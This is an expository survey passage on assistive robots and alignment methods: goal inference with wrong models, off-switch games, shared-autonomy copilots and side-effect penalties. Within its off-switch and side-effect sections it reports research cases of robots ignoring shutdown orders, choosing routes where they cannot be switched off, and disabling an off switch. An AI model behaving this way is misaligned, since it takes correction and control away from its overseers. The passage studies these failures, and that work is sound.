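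A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. One model matches the frequency of each behaviour exactly, yet it gives the nine true goals a joint probability of only 0.125. A worse predictor gives them 0.148, after correcting a miscount in the printed proof. The robot starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, though twice as many observations come from people with the second goal, and the worse model's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, the better predictor would also have been better at inferring goals. Fixing one part of a wrong model can therefore make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

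### When both sides share a code

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that reads people's actions as signals can give them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their block-building game, a block at the side fits either shape X or shape Y, and a block on top fits only Y. A person can't get a literal robot to build X if it initially gives X a probability below one third. Their "pragmatic" robot takes a side block to mean X and a top block to mean Y, so the person can get either shape whatever the robot's initial beliefs.

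The benefit depends on how many people use the code. Suppose 10% of people want X. The literal robot always builds Y, which satisfies the other 90%. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who uses the code. But someone who wants Y and doesn't know the code puts a block at the side half the time and gets X. The pragmatic robot satisfies more people than the literal robot only if at least 78% of those who want Y use the code. If 30% of people want X, the threshold falls to 14%.

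These averages don't show whether people can correct the robot's mistakes. The literal robot fails everyone who wants X, and they have no way to correct it. But someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn the code and succeed next time. Once both sides know the code, a side block is in effect an order for X, so obeying the order and inferring the goal lead to the same action.

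The method also relies on people being precise. If the probability of X starts at 10%, the paper's formulas put it at about 48% after a side block when the robot assumes a β of 10 and treats its own responses as fairly noisy (a β of 1), and at 86% when the assumed β is 20. The literal robot's estimate never exceeds 18%. These results come from theory and calculation, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants. Their guarantee also requires every goal to have its own signal, which the person must be able to send without giving anything up.

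### The order to stop

Disobedience matters most when the order is to stop. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the person either approves the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational person approves the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth

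E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.8. Even if the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.68. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.97 and waiting for this fallible person only 0.89. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply add more uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful,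 and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

A misspecified model can remove the doubt that makes the robot defer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives a robot a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and the robot doesn't know such errors are possible. In 5% of all cases, the error makes it ignore an order to shut down, for a loss of 50. This alone lowers the average result by 2.5, and the best possible result is 2, so no way of giving orders makes the robot worth using. A wrong prior can cause the same failure.

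Carey then programmed the robot to obey every shutdown order, whatever it inferred, and the average became 0.9. Obedience worked better here because it didn't depend on the faulty reward function. The improvement vanished when the robot could take a route on which the person couldn't shut it down, because the faulty robot took it. A large reward for shutting down didn't help either, because even a robot without the error then shut itself down. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module and a slight incentive for the robot to keep it.

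Always waiting for approval also has a drawback when the robot knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot's help deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the robot knows which version its deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on version 1.0 and 5 points on version 2.0. Running version 1.0 code on version 2.0 loses 1 point, and running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 loses 5.

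If the robot always waits, it averages at most 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, it averages 1.75, even though the person is perfectly rational. But if the robot could tell the person which version the code was for, waiting would earn 2 points, so explaining the choice and then obeying is better here than acting alone.

### Can an assistant notice that its model is wrong?

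An assistant could use inference while its model fits and fall back on obedience when it doesn't. Milli and colleagues tested a simple version in which a robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers. For each of these orders, the robot finds the feature weights that best fit that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action. If its list of features is adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot obeys every later order as well. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

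The check would detect the volume control that can't represent medium, but not the person who wants B at weekends, because any single order for B or C fits some fixed preference. Carey describes another failure the check would miss. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and records both under the same name, will predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the check, then perform the bad action every time.

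*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β as a measure of fit. The robot estimates β for each candidate goal instead of fixing it in advance. If the person's input would be a poor choice under every goal, all the estimates are low. For example, the person watering plants took 60% of their steps towards door B, so the best-fitting β is only 0.4 for B and 0 for C.

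When someone pushes a robot arm to correct it, the robot estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ sets how much people mind effort. If the model's only feature is height above the table, a push straight down is efficient and gives a high β̂. A mostly sideways push wastes effort according to the model, so β̂ is low and the robot learns little from it.

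Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm carrying a cup. On tasks where they corrected something the robot had no feature for, its final movements were significantly closer to the desired ones than those of a robot with a fixed β. On the other tasks, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because it still couldn't learn what they wanted.

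When this robot has low confidence, it keeps its old goal and largely ignores the correction. This avoids a misleading update to its estimate but doesn't protect the person's control. If someone keeps turning a cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the robot will keep returning to its own plan. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) instead give the person more control when the robot's confidence is low. The robot blends the person's commands with its own. The person's share is 1/β̂, capped at 1, where β̂ is the robot's confidence estimate for the most likely goal. When β̂ is 4, the person supplies a quarter of the command, and when it is 1 or less, the person has full control.

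In a test on a simulated arm, an expert steered towards a goal that wasn't on the robot's list. A method based on the probabilities of the listed goals soon treated a wrong one as certain and took all control away from the user. Another method, based on distance, took over when the arm passed near a listed goal. Zurek and colleagues' robot left the user in charge because its confidence estimates stayed low, and it could then learn the new goal from demonstrations. In a further study with non-experts, their robot also outperformed earlier methods on unknown goals and still performed well on known ones.

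Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a switch from inference to a structural proxy. Its fallback was direct control, which is only useful if the person can do the task alone. On Du and colleagues' grid, where the person couldn't move the blocks, removing the assistant's help would leave them trapped. Neither Bobu and colleagues nor Zurek and colleagues tested a switch to empowerment or another measure of options.

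How good the detector must be depends on the harm from wrong help. Suppose correct help is worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.8, and the goal is missing from the list in 10% of tasks. If wrong help is worth 0, a crude detector is good enough: one that catches 90% of the missing goals does better than always inferring the goal, as long as it raises false alarms in fewer than 40% of the other tasks. But if wrong help does ten times as much harm as correct help does good, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate must catch more than 85% of the missing goals to do better than always using the fallback.

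A detector's misses may also affect the same people repeatedly. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to show the robot arm how to keep a cup away from their bodies, which it had no feature for. Some of the routes also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence fell with all 12 demonstrations, because the other routes did not avoid the laptop. A person who always sits in the same place might never provide that contrast.

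This detector would also miss the person who wants B at weekends, because their orders fit a constant preference for C with a β of about 0.9, which looks like ordinary carelessness. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a goal missing from its list for slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as the list gets richer. The robot could ask whether the person meant an order for B before refusing it.

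## Do robots help more by steadying control than by predicting the target?

Zurek and colleagues' robot gives control back to the person when no goal fits. That doesn't help a pilot who knows where to land but reacts too slowly to keep the craft upright. In shared autonomy, an assistant (or "copilot") can predict where the person is heading and move there. It can also correct unsafe or unsteady commands and leave the destination to the person.

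Designs that steady control and designs that predict the target are both common. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace shared control back to space robotics in the early 1970s, when systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory inferred the operator's task from the operator's input. Of the 195 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, 22 inferred intentions or goals. Another 24 used compliance control, which lets a robot yield on contact, and 14 used virtual fixtures, which are software barriers or guide rails. The studies tend to be small, with a median of ten participants among papers that tested more than two.

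### Moving towards a predicted target

The simplest way to use a prediction is to mix the robot's movement with the person's. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, call this policy blending:

robot action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the person's command, P is the robot's own movement towards the predicted target, and α sets the robot's share of control. Suppose the person steers right at full speed while the robot steers left at full speed. With α at 0.3, the arm moves right at 40% of full speed, so the person can overcome a wrong prediction. With α at 0.6, the arm moves left.

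In a 2012 experiment, eight people moved their own arms to steer a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects. HERB's confidence was

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted target and D is a constant. In a timid mode, α rose with confidence but stopped at a limit. In an aggressive mode, HERB took control once its confidence passed a threshold. On half the tasks, HERB headed for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one. A wrong prediction could then strengthen itself, because pulling the arm towards the wrong object made HERB more confident.

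Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and wrong predictions made them 30 seconds longer. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower than the timid one overall, but on hard tasks with a correct prediction it was faster for every participant. We can learn little from the overall figure about a robot that is wrong one time in twenty. Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

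A robot that helps only with the most likely target gives no help while it is unsure which target that is. Javdani and colleagues avoided this problem by applying hindsight optimisation to shared autonomy. For each possible movement, the robot calculates the effort that would remain for every target and averages these amounts, weighted by each target's probability. It then chooses the movement with the lowest average. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that it will learn the true target immediately after the movement.

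Suppose a person wants a robot arm to reach either a bottle or a box, both far away and in directions at right angles to each other. A 10 cm step towards the bottle brings the arm 10 cm closer to the bottle but no closer to the box. A 10 cm step midway between them brings it about 7 cm closer to both. If the two are equally likely to be the target, the middle step is better, because the direct step brings the arm only 5 cm closer to the target on average. The direct step is better only when the bottle's probability exceeds about 71%. The robot can therefore help before it knows the target, though it still needs a list of possible targets.

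### Correcting commands without a target

Some operators make mistakes that hide their target. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that systematic errors can prevent standard goal inference from recovering what a user intends. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, avoid inferring the target altogether. Their copilot adds a correction, a_r, to each command and learns to

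minimise E‖a_r‖, subject to J > d

where E‖a_r‖ is the average size of the correction, J is a score for safe operation and d is the minimum acceptable score. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, the score penalises crashes, leaving the screen and fuel use, and a further term encourages slow, upright flight. Nothing in the score depends on where the player wants to land. Keeping corrections small matters because a copilot that only had to avoid collisions could cancel every command and stay still.

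Schaff and Walter trained this copilot with programs that imitated nine novice players, including their mistakes. Without help, these programs crashed in 99.6% of games. The copilot cut that to 1.5%, but the programs still landed at the right place in only 0.3% of games. Sixteen people using the same copilot landed successfully about 90% of the time. The copilot could keep the craft from crashing, but it needed a pilot who could steer to the target.

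All sixteen participants did significantly better with the copilot than with a placebo that passed on their commands unchanged. The copilot also helped them fly to a floating target, although it had never trained on that task. These tests show that goal-free correction works, but they don't compare it with prediction. Participants in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* landed between 30% and 80% of the time, using copilots that had learned from the task's reward. Schaff and Walter caution against comparing the results strictly, because the lander in that earlier study had sturdier legs but coarser controls.

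Their results with a simulated drone were weaker. Of 16 people, 11 crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot often overrode people's commands in order to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time. This problem was extreme in a simulation with a copilot trained with a "laggy" pilot, which often repeated its previous action. The copilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23% to 1%, but also cut its success rate from 68% to 6%. Copilots trained with other simulated pilots didn't do this, so a copilot that never infers a goal can still fail because of the model of pilot behaviour used in training.

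### An empowerment bonus for landing

Du and colleagues tested whether a bonus for keeping the lander controllable would improve a copilot that was already learning to land. They built on the method in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which replaces a player's command only if the command is worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the goal. Neither could see the landing site, and neither used an explicit reward model. Each stored the player's last 20 commands and could learn to pick up hints about the target from them. They differed only in that one also received a bonus for the variance in the lander's possible future positions, a rough substitute for empowerment.

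The table shows how often simulated pilots landed successfully.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

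The bonus helped the noisy pilot most, perhaps because wrong commands mislead a copilot that infers the target from them. It made almost no difference to the laggy pilot. These results are for the best copilot found for each pilot, and Du and colleagues chose a bonus weight of 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. Some of the advantage could therefore come from having more versions to choose from.

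Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it, a highly significant difference. The result supports adding a measure of control to a copilot that also learns from success, but it doesn't support replacing target prediction with that measure.

The bonus may also have sped up learning, like the choice score in the game of tag, because it gives feedback at every step. Each copilot had only 500 practice games with a simulated pilot before playing with a participant. With much more training, the copilot without the bonus might have caught up.

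When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. A lander in the air has many possible future positions, while one on the ground has hardly any, so landing ends the bonus. Suppose landing earns 200 points more than running out of time but gives up 900 steps of flight, each with a variance score of 50. Ignoring discounting, the lost bonus is 45,000 points times the bonus weight. At a weight of 0.001 that is 45 points, so landing is better, but at 0.01 it is 450 points, so hovering is better. A designer has to know how much landing matters to choose a suitable weight.

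### Learning what a command means

A copilot can't steady a command that it can't interpret. Someone controlling a machine with eye movements or hand gestures may have no obvious way to signal "left". Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, train an interface to translate such signals without knowing the person's task. The interface tries to increase

I(x; s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

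where x is the command, s is the state before it and s′ is the state after it. The score is high when people use varied commands and each command is easy to identify from what happened next.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. The score alone can't confirm this. Someone pressing keys at random on a working keyboard would get the highest possible score, because each letter on the screen reveals which key they pressed.

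Reddy and colleagues tested whether the score tracks success by applying it to 540,000 time steps from earlier studies. In those studies, people used their eyes to type or to guide a simulated robot arm to a switch or a bottle, or played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. Across five datasets, the average rank correlation between the score and performance was 0.43. The interface with the highest average score was also the most successful in every dataset, although some datasets contained only two interfaces.

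One set of Lunar Lander data at first gave a strong negative correlation. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, so players had less influence over the next moment but more over the rest of the game. After seeing the negative result, Reddy and colleagues measured influence on the end of the game instead, and the correlation became positive. They acknowledge that a designer must know in advance how soon a command should take effect.

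They then tested the method on 12 people moving a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. The program tried up to 30 angles per person, with ten attempts at each, and used the score to choose each new angle. In under half an hour, it found angles that let people reach targets much faster than random ones did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a full reversal. A reversed mouse carries as much information as a normal one, and people found it fairly easy to compensate for the reversal. One participant said a 90-degree rotation was the hardest.

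In a harder test, Reddy, an expert user and the only player, used hand gestures to play Lunar Lander. After 200 games, the interface, which had just eight adjustable numbers, usually let Reddy avoid crashing and occasionally land. Neither experiment compared the method with an interface that inferred the user's goal.

### Do operators want more help?

People don't always prefer more robot autonomy, even when it improves their performance. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, studied a wheelchair-mounted arm with a few people who had spinal cord injuries. Dragan and Srinivasa report that these users preferred the manual mode. The man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' case study also ranked direct control first, although assistance made him faster.

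Another study, by You and Hauser, found aggressive assistance better. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the disagreement to task difficulty. In their own experiment, everyone favoured aggressive help when the task was hard and the prediction was right, and participants clearly preferred timid help when the prediction was wrong. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, opinions were split, and some people accepted a slightly slower robot to feel more in control. Participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake. They couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

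Goal-free help can also fail to make people feel clearly more in control. In Du and colleagues' survey, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the bonus made the lander steadier but gave them less control over its side thrusters. In the cursor study, people were much more likely to say that the interface improved over time when it was trained than when it was random, but they also did not feel significantly more in control.

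Schaff and Walter's participants rated the Lunar Lander copilot as more responsive than the placebo, even though only the placebo carried out every command exactly. People may judge responsiveness by whether the craft goes where they intended. If so, a copilot can change many commands without seeming to take over, as long as the changes serve the person's purpose.

### Has target prediction improved enough?

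Predicting a target once required a designer to list the possible targets in advance. *CASPER* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to interpret short stretches of a person's control input. The robot then carries out a matching skill from a library. In user studies, CASPER improved performance and satisfaction and reduced mental effort compared with direct control and earlier assistive systems.

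Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, let the list of goals change as the person works. They use a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses and regularly replaces them:

1. A language model looks at a description of the scene and recent events, and repeatedly proposes goals such as "open the oven".
2. The program merges duplicates and estimates its coverage as 1 − f/n, where n is the number of proposals and f is the number of goals proposed only once. It stops when coverage reaches 95%.
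3. It compares the person's joystick movement with the movement each goal would require, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. If one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot supplies 10% of the combined command. If the person's movement points away from every goal, they get full control.

With 20 proposals and one goal that appeared only once, coverage is 95%. This suggests that the language model would propose few new goals if sampled again, but the person's goal may still be missing. Suppose the person heads for an unlisted object, in a direction 60 degrees from goal A and 100 degrees from goal B. Because the movement points partly towards A, the robot doesn't return full control. If β is 1, each update nearly doubles the odds in favour of A. From even odds, A reaches a weight of 0.88 after three updates, and the robot starts helping with the wrong goal. The person can still easily overrule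 the robot because its share of control is so small.

Twelve people compared Fu and colleagues' system with direct control and two other assistants, *CASPER* and Zhou and colleagues' SAPS. On tasks for which the robots had prepared skills or training, Fu and colleagues' system succeeded more often and took less time than the other two assistants. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of direct control, but people spent less time operating the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred it.

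Participants complained that *CASPER* kept interrupting them with wrong predictions. Fu and colleagues ran both *CASPER* and their own system on GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker language model than the best ones available in late 2026, so newer models might make fewer of these mistakes. But better predictions would not have fixed SAPS, because people told it their goal aloud. They still said it often resisted their inputs, and eight of the 12 ranked it last.

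On the first attempt at an unfamiliar task, Fu and colleagues' system had no relevant skills, and the person had to do everything. On the third attempt, its success rate was 100%, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Participants repeated these tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

These results weaken the argument that a robot should ignore goals because nobody can list them all. They provide less evidence about the value of steadying control, since the study didn't test a goal-free copilot. Such a copilot would also have had less to do than in Lunar Lander, because a robot arm over a table can stay still while the person thinks, whereas a spacecraft keeps falling.

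Knowing the target is also not enough when a task requires great precision. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a robot arm to mesh gears, insert pegs and thread nuts with less than a millimetre of clearance. Its copilot adds small corrections without explicitly inferring what the operator wants. The goal still shaped the copilot's behaviour, because its training included a reward for completing the task. In tests with twelve novices and four experienced operators, the copilot generally raised success rates and reduced completion times compared with direct control.

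Sha and colleagues also used simulation to compare the copilot that made small corrections with one that pulled commands towards an expert's likely actions. When the simulated operator replayed people's recorded commands, average progress on the nut task was 16% without help, 27% with expert guidance and 81% with small corrections. With an expert operator, guidance reduced progress from 61% to 28%, while corrections raised it to 74%. But when the operator was a network trained to imitate people, progress was higher with guidance (34%) than with corrections (21%). Both copilots had learned the task in advance, so these differences come from how they adjusted the operator's commands, not from which of them knew the goal.

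## Does avoiding irreversible changes protect against a wrong reward?

Unlike a copilot, whose pilot still chooses where to land, a robot with a written reward may work alone, and the reward may leave out something important. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward has no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot breaks it to save a few steps, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair it.

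A designer could have the robot infer what people think of broken vases, or penalise it for any change it can't undo, whatever people think of that change. The penalty is a structural proxy only for the part of the reward that the designer left out, because the robot still has a stated task.

### Penalising lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot its task reward minus λ · d. Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and λ sets how much that counts. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

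d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

where b is the baseline state, c is the current state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest version it is the probability of ever getting there. In a discounted version, states that take longer to reach count for less.

In a grid with two rows and three columns, the robot starts at the top left, the goal is at the top right, and the vase stands between them. The robot can reach the goal in two steps by going through the vase or in four by going around it. It can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. The robot can reach all 11 from the start but only six after breaking the vase, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the robot loses 1 point per step and receives the penalty once, it takes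 the detour whenever λ is above 4.4.

Earlier methods checked only whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act received the maximum penalty, so once a robot had broken one vase, breaking a hundred more added nothing to the penalty. Relative reachability penalizes further damage, but less each time. If we ignore the robot's position, breaking the first of many vases puts half of all arrangements out of reach, and breaking the second removes half of the rest. The added penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth.

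### Why random goals can protect an unstated one

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost goals instead of lost states. Their robot has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the robot could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing.

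Random goals can protect the vase even though they contain no information about what people want. In the small grid, a random goal gives each of the 11 states a random value between 0 and 1. A patient robot with this goal would go to the most valuable state and stay there. The vase is intact in five of the 11 states, so breaking it makes the most valuable state unreachable for 45% of such goals. With five random goals, the chance that this happens for at least one is about 95%.

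The penalty is also large enough to make the detour worthwhile. The best of 11 random values averages 0.92 and the best of six averages 0.86, so breaking the vase reduces what the robot could attain by about 6%. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.04 on a task worth 1, while the robot loses roughly 0.01 by taking the detour.

The method relies on different goals having needs in common. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. In one of the paper's test grids, the robot could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, and five random goals were enough to keep it from doing so. Turner and colleagues argue that if goals had little in common, a designer would need to draw an enormous number to get one that protected the crate.

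Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also prove a bound. If the robot can get from one state to another within k steps, and back within k steps, then moving between them changes the attainable value of any goal by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

when rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. With γ at 0.97 and k at 2, that is less than 2 points out of a possible 33. An irreversible change could cost nearly all 33. The bound holds for every goal, including the one nobody wrote down.

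The bound covers only what the robot could still achieve afterwards, not what happens in the meantime. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit for ten minutes has made a reversible change, but someone could die during that time. The bound also concerns the robot's abilities, not the person's. A robot could move medicine to a shelf that only it can reach and lose almost none of its own abilities. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain reachable through other people's actions while a bystander's own actions no longer make any difference.

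### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can turn a safeguard into a source of new damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested three.

Using the starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, makes the robot responsible for everything that happens, even changes it didn't cause. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, relative reachability with this baseline scored 0, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

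The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. With this baseline, the robot leaves the customer to eat, but it may undo its own good work. In another grid, the robot earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt. The robot scored 0.98 with no penalty and 0 with discounted relative reachability. The undiscounted version avoided this fault because it doesn't penalize lifting the vase, which is reversible.

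Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot is penalized for each change only once. This baseline gave good results on both belts. It also worked on a grid with a box that could get stuck in a corner, where the robot with no penalty scored 0. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking after the robot puts it on a moving belt, the program has to simulate what would happen next. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so a robot driver judged against that crash would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

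The robot can't learn from any baseline which irreversible acts are useful. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid it. A penalty permits it if the omelette is worth enough, so the penalty's weight, λ, must be high enough to save the vase and low enough to allow the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ separately for each penalty and grid, using a hidden score that reflected the designer's true preferences. Their results therefore show how well a penalty can work with the right weight, but a designer who has forgotten about the vase doesn't have that score.

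Turner and colleagues compared a similar set of designs on five small grids, each built to expose one fault.

| Safeguard | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Keeps vase it rescued | Lets others' work continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
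| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in a robot's options as well as losses, because a robot that disables its off switch has more options than one that people are about to shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling the switch. But penalizing gains also discourages it from making useful improvements. All the safeguards in the table used a perfect model of what each action would lead to. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned by trial and error disabled the switch even with the stepwise baseline, because the benefit of disabling it came too late to show up in the penalty.

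Both of these papers compare penalties with one another and with no safeguard. Neither includes a robot that tried to learn what people wanted.

### From small grids to SafeLife

These grids have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. According to the paper, both penalties needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like this one.

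In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested an agent that earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward ignored the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. In a world this large, learning how well the agent could pursue completely random goals would have taken far too much data, so the researchers used a single, simpler goal instead. A neural network compressed each picture of the game into one number, and the agent tried to preserve its ability to make that number large.

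| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no safeguard | Task reward, compared with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting state prevented more damage in two of the four tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The other three tasks had no random changes, which suits this kind of penalty because the agent causes almost every change to a green cell.

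Some results are hard to explain. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the opposite of the result in the small grids. The higher rewards suggest that the penalty may also have made the task easier to learn, as the empowerment bonus may have done in Lunar Lander. The main tests used the same levels as training, though the method still beat the agent without a safeguard when every game took place on a new level. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving altogether. The method was again compared only with agents that had no safeguard or a simpler penalty, so the experiment shows that preserving the ability to pursue a random goal can prevent damage at scale, but not that it does so better than inferring the person's goal.

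### Inferring preferences from an unbroken vase

A robot may be able to learn about the vase without asking anyone. If people have walked through a room for years and a fragile vase in their way is still standing, they probably avoided it on purpose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can infer from a clean carpet beside a paved path that it should keep off the carpet.

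The robot sees only the room as it is on the first day, s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. The robot assumes that the person acted on their preferences with some noise. It then picks the θ that makes the room's state most likely, taking into account how likely each θ was beforehand, and adds the resulting reward to its stated reward.

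Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would walk through it on half of all crossings, and someone who cared would always go around it. If the vase is unbroken after one crossing, the odds that the person cares about it double. If it is unbroken after ten, the odds are 1,024 times what they were at the start. The robot therefore needs a rough idea of how long people have been in the room.

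This study is valuable because it tests inference and relative reachability on the same tasks. It uses the undiscounted version of the relative reachability penalty with an inaction baseline.

| Task | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest route | Spares it | Spares it |
| Toy train moving around a track | Spares it | Spares it |
| Apples to pick, with no stated reward | Does nothing | Picks them |
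| Battery needed to keep the train running, train in the reward | Succeeds only if λ is small | Succeeds |
| Same, train left out of the reward | Lets the train stop | Keeps it running |
| Vase far from the person's usual route | Spares it | Breaks it |

The apples are an unfair test of a penalty, because a penalty can only discourage actions. The batteries are a better test. Using up a battery is irreversible, so the penalty discouraged it, but the person wanted the train to run. The robot that inferred preferences saw that one battery was already used up and the train was running, and concluded that using up batteries was fine. This is another case of the omelette problem, which evidence about preferences solved here and the penalty did not.

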